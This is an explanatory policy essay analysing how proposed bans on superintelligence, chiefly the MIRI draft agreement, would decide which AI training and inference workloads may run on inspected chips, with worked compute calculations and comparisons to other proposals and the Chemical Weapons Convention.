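# Permitted uses of AI chips in inspected facilities under a ban on superintelligence

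## The proposed ban and the chips it leaves in use

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would be substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Some researchers and legislators want governments to ban its development, and some of their proposals, none of which is in force, would enforce the ban by controlling hardware. States would move the specialised chips that train and run AI models into declared data centres, let inspectors in, and allow certain kinds of computing to continue there. These could include running existing chatbots, training small scientific models, forecasting the weather and simulating physical systems.

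The most detailed text of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It contains fifteen draft articles that governments could sign, with a commentary on each. The paper argues that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values, that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that a risk this large justifies a halt, for decades if necessary. Experts disagree about the risk, as the paper acknowledges, but that is a separate question from whether the agreement would work.

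### Training, inference and how to measure them

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means any computation that changes those numbers. The MIRI draft includes pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), later fine-tuning for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters based on the model's successes and failures. Inference means running the model without changing its parameters, as when chips compute a reply to a user's question.

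Scher and colleagues want to preserve inference on existing models and stop the training of stronger ones, but the same chips can be used for both inference and training. A data centre could switch from answering questions to training a model within a day.

Engineers measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, performs 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The draft uses this rate as its unit, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A single H100 running constantly at its full FP16 speed would need about 96 years to do that.

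### Why the ban works through chips

Progress in AI has come from more computation and from better algorithms. Algorithms are ideas and code that are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives these bottlenecks as the reason for controlling hardware, since software is considerably harder to police than nuclear weapons.

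Large installations are also hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The draft limits computation as a proxy for what a model can do. Limiting ability directly would be preferable, according to the paper, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The paper also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 FLOP now, and a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and better chips. States would enforce these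 restrictions mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work outside data centres.

### Outline of the MIRI draft

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical rules. The Coalition Technical Body would propose those rules, keep the registers of chips and coordinate inspections. Its Director-General could change a training threshold alone in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, since Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on drawing their own conclusions.

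The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each of the three thresholds that govern training. The post-training figure follows from the paper's assumptions for the other two.

| Threshold | Size of run | Rule above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition on further training of an existing model | about 73 days |
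| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition on any training run | about 2 years |

Post-training normally means further training after a model's first large run, but the draft also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their developers had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, so a limit on post-training is meant to stop people from improving them much. The Strict Threshold is a little below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, so with present algorithms the best new models allowed under the agreement would generally be weaker than the best old ones still running.

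The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for in a half-finished model. It presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended.

A second rule governs where chips may be, and it depends on whether they form a covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard servers of eight H100s in one building therefore qualify, but two do not. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

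Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to locate every covered chip cluster, register it and bring it into an inspected facility. Most of the world's chips would not have to be moved, because large data centres could stay where they are, and in private ownership, if they accepted monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, but their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

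Verification inside these facilities is continuous and on site. Scher and colleagues list inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, operator statements about what the chips are doing, and reruns of that work to check those statements. They insist on physical presence because they expect owners to get around remote monitoring on today's chips.

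### The arithmetic behind the 16-chip line

The line of 16 H100s comes from a short calculation. An H100 works twice as fast in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, as in FP16, so its peak rate there is about 1,978 trillion operations a second. Real training runs leave chips idle part of the time. The authors assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and this brings the rate back to 989 trillion. Then:

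- 16 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Using FP8 speeds up a run but does not reduce its official size, because the draft counts the FP16 equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

The owner of a small, legal, uninspected cluster could reach the Monitored Threshold in a week, but would need to run half a million dollars' worth of hardware for two years to reach the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues find that acceptable. The post-training limit is much more worrying, because someone with 16 H100s and a downloaded model could pass it after 73 days with no inspector in the building. A lower size limit for uninspected clusters would help, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible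 revision, but small clusters are the hardest to find.

The 120-day deadline applies to every covered chip cluster, but the staged plan in the draft's appendix puts clusters above 100 H100-equivalents under monitoring by day 100 and those between 16 and 100 only by the second year. A cluster of 100 H100s needs about 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The owner of a slightly smaller cluster who illegally failed to report it could finish several prohibited runs before the authorities expected to find it. The draft limits the damage by setting the Strict Threshold below the level at which its authors think models become dangerous, but that judgement is based on 2025 algorithms.

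### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the newest version of the draft on 15 July 2026, under the same title, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They keep the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the threshold of 16 H100s, and repeat that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The ban depends on the United States and China, and neither government appears to have responded to the draft, though the American position on the general idea is clear. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). During his visit, he and President Xi Jinping reached a far narrower understanding that humans must always take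 part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The US Treasury Secretary disclosed the understanding in an interview, and it appears in no written statement from the talks.

Lawmakers in the US Congress presented a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements with other countries on AI safety standards, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (HK01, 2026). Until a federal review process is working, it would pause the development of systems that take more than 10^25 operations to train. That limit is ten times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, so the pause would still allow some training runs that MIRI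 wants to prohibit outright.

After the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Landes (2026) noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions of the proposed ban were both still in committee in November. The new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators, where an override needs 67, and at least 250 representatives, where it needs 290. He mentions an AI treaty with China only as something the United States might one day want.

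### Destroying chips, switching them off or keeping them in use

A state that has located its chips can destroy them, switch them off under guard, or let them run under supervision. The MIRI draft makes supervised use the default. If the Coalition Technical Body judges that it cannot verify what a facility's chips are doing, the operator must instead power them down, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and halting all new chip production, but decided against both.

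The proposal keeps the chips in use mainly so that people can still benefit from existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, and from applications that do not advance AI's general abilities. Supervised use is also meant to give states a reason to join, since only members could own or operate large stocks of AI chips. Similarly, a country without nuclear weapons may hold nuclear material on condition that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it. The draft weakens this incentive by letting outsiders rent chips in member states over the internet, under the same monitoring. According to the proposal, members could close off this access too.

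Leaving the chips in use shortens the breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to build superintelligence in defiance of the agreement and its success. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the chips and the factories were gone, a state might need a decade or more just to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others ample time to intervene. They say only that breakout might happen quickly if the chips remain. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in under three hours, though a superintelligence would presumably take far more computation.

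Several provisions are meant to recover some of the lost time. The Executive Council may cap annual chip production. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its covered chip clusters. If a state breaks out, the others may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, which are easier to carry out against a small number of known sites. These provisions do not restore a decade. The proposal accepts the loss on the grounds that inspectors can track chips and verify their use, though it describes the research behind such verification as nascent. It also assumes that the permitted work is harmless, stating that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference alone.

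## The rules that make a workload permitted or prohibited

Inspectors need a rule for deciding which jobs in a data centre may continue. The rule can depend on the kind of operation (training or inference), the size of the job, the AI techniques it uses, or its purpose. The MIRI draft combines all four, because any one alone would allow dangerous work and prohibit much harmless work.

### What an inspector must know

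A rule based on the type of operation would allow inference and ban training. Any change to a model's parameters would count as training, so an inspector would only need to know whether they had changed. Rewriting a prompt does not change them, so it would not count. Used alone, this rule would stop a biologist from training a tiny model to count cells on microscope slides. It would also allow a data centre to run thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that checking what a running model is working on is much harder than checking whether somebody is creating a new one.

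Enforcing a size limit requires counting operations and knowing which ones belong to the same run. Otherwise a developer could save the parameters halfway, stop, and call the second half a new run. The count is also a poor guide to what the finished model can do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for closing off superintelligence while keeping AI tools, gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4 and still outperforms people at its task. A narrow model for designing viruses might need just as little computation. Size limits also go out of date, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

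To check the training method, inspectors have to read the training code and compare it with a list of approved techniques, which the draft calls the AI Technique Whitelist. The list keeps new algorithms out of large runs, and an unlisted technique in a training plan would also be evidence of forbidden research. But the list does not stop a developer from using an approved technique with a hundred times as much computation. It would also delay harmless inventions, such as a new way of training on hospital scans, until someone added them.

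Purpose comes closest to what a ban is about, but it is the hardest of the four to check, because an inspector has to know what the operator intends and what anyone else could do with the model later. Training on chemistry papers may look much the same whether the goal is a drug-discovery tool or a general scientific reasoner. Aguirre, who favours narrow tools, admits that making a system very strong in one respect tends to make it more capable in others. He notes that driving a car is nominally a narrow task, but doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world.

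### How the MIRI draft combines them

Article IV applies the three training thresholds. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only techniques on the Whitelist, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in writing before it starts.

Article IV(4) makes a workload's purpose relevant by letting the Coalition Technical Body grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above the Strict Threshold under supervision, or create a presumption that the Technical Body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Carve-outs have no upper size limit, so a car company could in principle receive permission for a run larger than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3.

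Paragraph 4 does not make entirely clear which limits a carve-out lifts. It mentions the Strict Threshold but not the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, so a developer who wanted to adapt an old model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could not tell whether a carve-out would allow it. The paragraph also does not waive the Whitelist, which Article IV(5) applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, so a carved-out run would presumably still have to use approved methods.

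Article VIII applies a different kind of purpose test to workloads of every size. It restricts research into better or more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside inspected facilities, and improvements in AI chips. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Research with a good purpose can still fail that condition because of its results. A run of 10^20 FLOP needs no approval under Article IV, but it could still be illegal under Article VIII if it tested a much more efficient way to train language models. A cancer laboratory that accidentally discovered such a method would have to report it.

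The boundary is less clear for inference. The commentary on Article VIII supports restricting better inference algorithms as well, since they also make models more capable. But the article lists only training methods and chips, and the definitions exclude prompting from the methods of creating frontier models. A company that found a much better way to prompt an old model might not know whether the restrictions covered it.

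### Allowed by default or off by default

These rules classify workloads, but Article VII(3) provides for powering down chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, whatever those chips are running. A hospital's old chatbot could meet every other requirement and still be shut down because inspectors could not rule out a hidden training run on the same machines.

The draft allows inference and small training runs unless another rule prohibits them, and it prohibits medium-sized training runs unless inspectors approve them. It also requires chips in inspected facilities to be off unless inspectors can verify their use.

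Allowing everything that no rule forbids is easy to administer, but a dangerous technique stays legal until somebody recognises the danger. Requiring an official to approve every workload first prevents this, but people doing harmless work have to wait, and they wait longer as applications pile up. The draft exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP, which spares inspectors most of this paperwork. According to the draft, hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident.

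The effect of Article VII(3) depends largely on how the Technical Body interprets "sufficient assurance", for which the draft sets no error rate or confidence level. Because the draft describes verification research as nascent, a strict interpretation could keep most large facilities switched off at first, while a lenient one might never require any to be switched off.

### Who can change the list

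The Coalition Technical Body maintains the Whitelist and grants the carve-outs, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power covers the training thresholds, the size of covered chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but Article III does not extend it to the Whitelist or carve-outs. If an approved technique turned out to be dangerous, the Director-General would have to lower a threshold or change the boundaries of restricted research, and either country could let that change lapse after the thirty days.

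Any one country can veto a proposal to add a technique to the Whitelist or remove one from it. The veto on additions suits a cautious regime, but the veto on removals could let a country that was profiting from a dangerous method keep it legal. Because the Whitelist would be so difficult to change, its first version would matter a great deal, and the draft does not supply one.

Each country's inspectors can also block individual runs. For example, an American company planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would need a Chinese inspector's signature, and the inspector could refuse without giving a reason. This protects China against a disguised superintelligence project, but it would also let China delay a competitor's product. A carve-out may not prevent such delays, because it creates a presumption of approval by the Technical Body and does not mention the national inspectors.

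The weakest point is the veto's effect on Article VII(3). Article III does not require a country to abstain from decisions about its own data centres. If a finding that chips are unverifiable can be vetoed, the United States could block an order to switch off American chips, and China could do the same for its own. The rule would then be most binding on the countries least likely to build superintelligence. If either the United States or China used its veto this way, the other could start a dispute or threaten to leave.

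### Two other proposals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for a ban. The book's online treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares most of its wording and all three training thresholds with the MIRI draft. Aguirre's proposal is looser, and its limits are high enough for much of today's AI industry to carry on.

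| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on training | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for old models | Same limits | Above 10^27 FLOP, including all earlier training |
| Lower threshold | Written approval from 10^22 FLOP | Report from 10^22 FLOP; silence for 30 days means approval | Report from 10^25 FLOP |
| Cap on running models | No fixed cap | No fixed cap | 10^20 FLOP/s |
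| List of approved methods | Yes | No | No |
| Exceptions for particular uses | Technical Body grants them; either superpower can veto | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member council | Lighter liability for weak, narrow or passive systems |

The treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives no country a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat on the treaty's council, and member states elect the other ten members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the council could tighten an outdated limit over American or Chinese objections. The two superpowers would have less reason to sign a treaty without a veto, and Scher and colleagues designed their draft primarily to win the support of both.

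It is more lenient on individual runs in one respect. A run may go ahead if the treaty agency does not answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. It is stricter on research, restricting improvements to frontier methods that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. It contains no clause encouraging applied work. A team that redesigned a language model to run more efficiently could fall under the restriction even if the model became no more capable.

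Of the three, only Aguirre sets a fixed cap on the rate of computation for running models. The cap is 10^20 FLOP/s for one connected system, which equals about 100,000 H100s at full FP16 speed. He wants to prevent a system from running so fast that people cannot keep up with it. Chips in large clusters would need regularly renewed permission from a remote "governor", so they too would stop by default if permission is not renewed.

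His limit of 10^27 total FLOP also restricts inference, because the total for an answer includes every computation that could have changed it, including the model's training, the preparation of its data, and the computation behind earlier AI outputs that the answer drew on. The count stops only where a person has made a significant change to the input. An AI agent that kept building on its own work at the maximum rate of 10^20 FLOP per second would reach the limit in 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, minus the share already used in training. Copies that never exchanged information would apparently count separately.

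This closes a gap in the MIRI draft, which sets no limit on how long or how fast an old model may work on a problem. It also makes inspection much harder, because an inspector would have to trace an answer back through every system that contributed to it. A meter on the chips could record the rate of computation but not which outputs fed into which.

Aguirre sorts systems below his caps by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems weak in all three face no special requirements, while those strong in all three need approval before training. These properties indicate danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but developers would have to predict them before the model exists, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so reliably.

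### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already restricts toxic chemicals by both purpose and quantity. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited", such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and amounts that fit the purpose.

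The Convention adds fixed limits for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have a history as weapons and few other uses. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring anything. A facility that makes more needs its government's approval and may make up to 10 kilograms a year for the same purposes. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Only a country's single small-scale facility may make larger amounts. Inspectors there check that the operator has declared the quantities correctly and that the total does not exceed 1 tonne, according to the text of the Convention in acts.co.za's *Implementation of Geneva Conventions Act, 2012* (2012).

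The MIRI thresholds closely resemble these chemical limits. Both leave small amounts unsupervised, require approval for medium amounts, and set a ceiling. Quantity is a better test for chemicals because a large amount is itself evidence of purpose. A pharmacist has no use for a tonne of nerve agent, but a training run of 10^23 FLOP could produce either a medical model or a stronger general one. A laboratory also uses up its 100 grams, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without limit.

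Lists of chemicals also go out of date more slowly than lists of AI methods. Member states first amended the Convention's lists in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, when they added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, according to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. The existing Schedule 1 declaration rules then applied to the additions (OPCW, 2020). The Convention can still work with an old list because its general definition of a weapon also covers unlisted toxic chemicals. The MIRI draft has a similar catch-all in Article I, which forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. That catch-all is harder to apply, because a laboratory can measure how poisonous a new compound is, but no comparable measurement exists for how far a new training method advances AI.

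### A hospital fine-tunes an old model

Suppose a hospital group wants to sort emergency patients by urgency. It downloads a language model with 70 billion parameters, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train before the agreement, and fine-tunes it on two million patient records. Each record contains about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and the training passes over them three times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

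6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (6 × 10^9 tokens) = 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

A rule that allowed only inference would prohibit the project, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The hospital could put its triage guidelines into the prompt instead, but the results would probably be worse.

Under the MIRI draft's size test, the project needs no approval. Sixteen H100s could finish it in under two days at the speed the draft assumes, so the hospital would not need an inspected facility. With 20 million records, the run would reach 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP and require both inspectors' signatures. With 80 million, it would slightly exceed 10^23 FLOP, and Article IV would prohibit it. The hospital might instead train in stages, adding a few million records each month. Neither Article II nor Article IV specifies whether successive runs on one model count together, so an inspector could not tell from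 the text whether this was routine maintenance or evasion.

The Whitelist would matter only for the 20-million-record version. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples would probably be on it, but inspectors would have to refuse the run if the hospital's engineers had devised a new form of reinforcement learning to improve the model's clinical reasoning. If the new method significantly improved general-purpose models, Article VIII might forbid it even in the small run.

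The hospital's purpose fits the draft well, since the draft names medical technology as a possible carve-out and encourages research on medical diagnostics. But the fine-tuned model could still write software and answer questions about physics, perhaps a little better than before. To be sure that only triage had improved, inspectors would have to test the model on unrelated tasks before and after training. The 80-million-record version would also be allowed only if the Technical Body decided that a carve-out can lift the post-training limit and neither superpower objected.

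Aguirre would add the original training to the new run, but the total of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP stays below his reporting threshold even with 80 million records. If the model matched expert nurses at triage and remained a general language model, however, it would be strong in two of his three properties, so the hospital would have to register the training. Before using the model on patients, it would also have to submit a safety case and pass independent audits. The MIRI draft has none of these requirements because it regulates the model's contribution to superintelligence and leaves patient safety to other laws.

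## Running models that already exist

Inference is most of what the MIRI draft is meant to preserve. A language model produces a reply in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together. In the second, called decode, they generate the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

### What a reply costs

For every token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, approximate the cost as:

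FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

The last term counts the operations for attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to earlier ones. For a model with 70 billion parameters, like the one the hospital downloaded, the first term comes to 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. With 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, which are typical for that size, attention adds less than a tenth when the context is 8,000 tokens long but nearly doubles the total at 100,000. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for those only the active parameters count. Training takes about three times as many operations per token because the chips must also compute how to adjust each parameter, which is why the hospital calculation used six operations per parameter.

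Decode, the stage in which a model generates tokens one after another, leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle because the chip has to read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The two chips read about 6.7 terabytes a second, which limits a single conversation to at most 48 tokens a second, although their arithmetic units could handle 14,000. Operators therefore serve many conversations at once, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for each of them.

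Suppose a facility with 1,000 H100s serves only this model and averages 10% of its peak FP16 speed over the day:

- 1,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.1 = 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 9.9 × 10^16 ÷ 1.4 × 10^11 = about 706,000 tokens a second
- 706,000 × 86,400 seconds = 6.1 × 10^10 tokens a day

Those 61 billion tokens would cover about 30 million exchanges a day, at 2,000 tokens for a prompt and its reply together. The 10% is an assumption, and a well-run facility might do several times better.

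After 117 days the facility would have performed 10^24 FLOP, as much as a training run at the Strict Threshold, but the model would be unchanged. An inspector therefore cannot tell from an operation count alone whether anyone has broken the rules. The inspector also has to know which model ran and whether its parameters changed.

### A register of existing models

Article V of the MIRI draft requires states to register their chips, but not their models. An agreement that allowed only existing models to run would need a list of them. The simplest list would record a cryptographic hash of each model's parameters, together with a cut-off date. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one parameter produces a different string. An inspector could hash the file an operator loads and look for the result on the list, although proving that the chips are running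 that file takes further checks.

If the cut-off date were the day the agreement takes effect, developers would have a strong incentive to rush through large training runs between signature and that day. An earlier date would remove that incentive but also exclude some models that people already use.

The register would also have to accept new models, because the draft allows training below 10^24 FLOP. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the Coalition Technical Body may ask for the finished model, and it could record the hash then. The run that produced the hospital's triage model was too small to need a report, so the model would be legal but missing from the register. Inspectors could accept the hospital's own evidence of how it trained the model, or they could bar unregistered models from inspected facilities, which would make the permission to train them much less useful.

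Operators often compress a model to save memory by converting its parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which changes its hash even though nobody has trained it further. To account for this, the register could list an approved conversion program and the hash of its output.

Several common ways of changing a model's behaviour would test this definition:

- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that someone trains separately and loads beside the original model. The original file keeps its hash, so inspectors would have to check every file of trained parameters. Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody would have to report training an adapter.
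- **Updates during use.** A speech recogniser might adjust its parameters to one speaker's voice. Each adjustment counts as training and produces a new hash. A register of fixed parameters would rule this out, which seems a modest loss, since an inspector could not easily distinguish a small adjustment from one step of a long run.
- **Long-term memory and retrieval.** Memory software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages. A model from 2025 could use a paper published in 2030 this way without any change to its hash. If the search program contains a trained model of its own, that model needs an entry too.
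- **Prompts improved automatically.** A program can try thousands of wordings and keep the one that scores best. The draft's definition of training includes search methods, but only when they optimise parameters, so this remains prompting. A variant optimises a string of numbers that the model receives in place of words. Those numbers come from the same methods as an adapter, and the register should probably treat them as one.
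- **Agent software.** This lets a model run code, search the web or use other tools, look at the results and continue until it finishes a task. None of it touches the parameters.

Agent software probably matters most. OpenAI (2025) reported that its small o4-mini model answered 99.5% of problems correctly on a difficult American school mathematics competition when it could run Python code. The company warned against comparing that score with those of models without tools. An inspector could not tell from a model's hash whether it had access to such tools.

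It seems more practical to register a hash of each model's parameters, and set separate rules for the tools it may use, than to register whole systems, including the software, tools and network access around each model. Operators change that software constantly, so a register of whole systems would need a new entry for every minor repair.

### Spending more computation on each task

A fixed model can also give better results when it uses more computation on a task, which is called inference scaling. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential scaling, in which the model reasons for longer before answering, from parallel scaling, in which it makes many attempts and a selection method chooses among them.

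Running many attempts in parallel can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, and an automatic test can identify a correct solution, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Without a test, the operator might take the most common answer, which can be wrong even when some attempts are correct.

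The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, accordingly expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. He draws on earlier research in which ten times as much inference often helped as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. From this he offers a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

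effective training = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord rounds this up to 27 and compares the model to one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The research behind the rule is consistent with anything from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, a hundredfold range.

The direct evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the last. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, and that most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation might be wasted on a model at the level of GPT-4. His main counterexample is OpenAI's o3. It used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini on a set of reasoning puzzles, and performance did not level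 off. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison mixes the effects of extra inference and better training.

OpenAI held the model fixed in one comparison. With Python, o3 scored 98.4% on the mathematics competition when it answered each question once, and 100% when it answered eight times and the most common answer was used. The test was too easy by then to show much about the benefit of extra attempts.

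A newer result suggests that extra inference is an imperfect substitute for better training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra, on attacks against recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often while generating far fewer tokens. A ban that froze training after Sol would have prevented that improvement, at least until someone found a way to match it by running Sol with more computation.

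Inference scaling also limits how many requests an inspected facility can handle. A request that uses 10,000 times the usual 2,000 tokens takes 20 million tokens and 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. The facility with 1,000 H100s could handle about 3,000 such requests a day instead of 30 million. Ord considers this a benefit for governance, because a developer that reaches a new level of ability through inference cannot immediately run as many copies.

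It would not stop somebody from making one elsewhere. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves uninspected, could process 20 million tokens in about half an hour at the same 10% utilisation by running the attempts in parallel. The request would use less than a three-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold, which would not apply anyway because the request involves no training.

### Counting or capping inference

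Existing AI laws rely heavily on training computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and that an American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. Ord argues that inference scaling undermines this approach, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. He thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, may already have matched a model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

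Counting inference toward the threshold would not easily fix the rule. A model either crosses a training threshold or does not, but the amount of inference depends on what each user does with the model. Ord calls this the difference between regulating dangerous objects and regulating dangerous uses. He suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but he admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries.

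The MIRI draft is less exposed than those laws because it stops large training runs outright and controls the chips that inference needs. Ord argues that downloadable models are less dangerous when their users must supply a lot of computation, and controlling chips would strengthen that effect. However, more inference would shrink the buffer that Scher and colleagues left below dangerous models. By Ord's rule, 27 times as much inference would use up a tenfold buffer.

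Caputo proposes that governments monitor inference computation, along with data and new algorithms. A limit on it could apply to the chips, the system or the task:

- **Chips.** Article VII(4) of the draft lets the Technical Body cap the FLOP/s or memory bandwidth of chips, to separate permitted inference from training or other prohibited workloads. Because decode depends on reading memory quickly, a bandwidth cap would slow down the hospital's chatbot as much as an attacker's.
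- **System.** The 20-million-token request would use about three hundredths of a second of Aguirre's allowance of 10^20 FLOP/s, so his cap does almost nothing about inference scaling on a single task.
- **Task.** A ceiling of, say, one million tokens per request would address inference scaling directly. Operators already count tokens to bill their customers. But a user could divide a task among several accounts or save the intermediate results and carry on the next day, and a law firm summarising an archive might need millions of tokens for an entirely ordinary reason.

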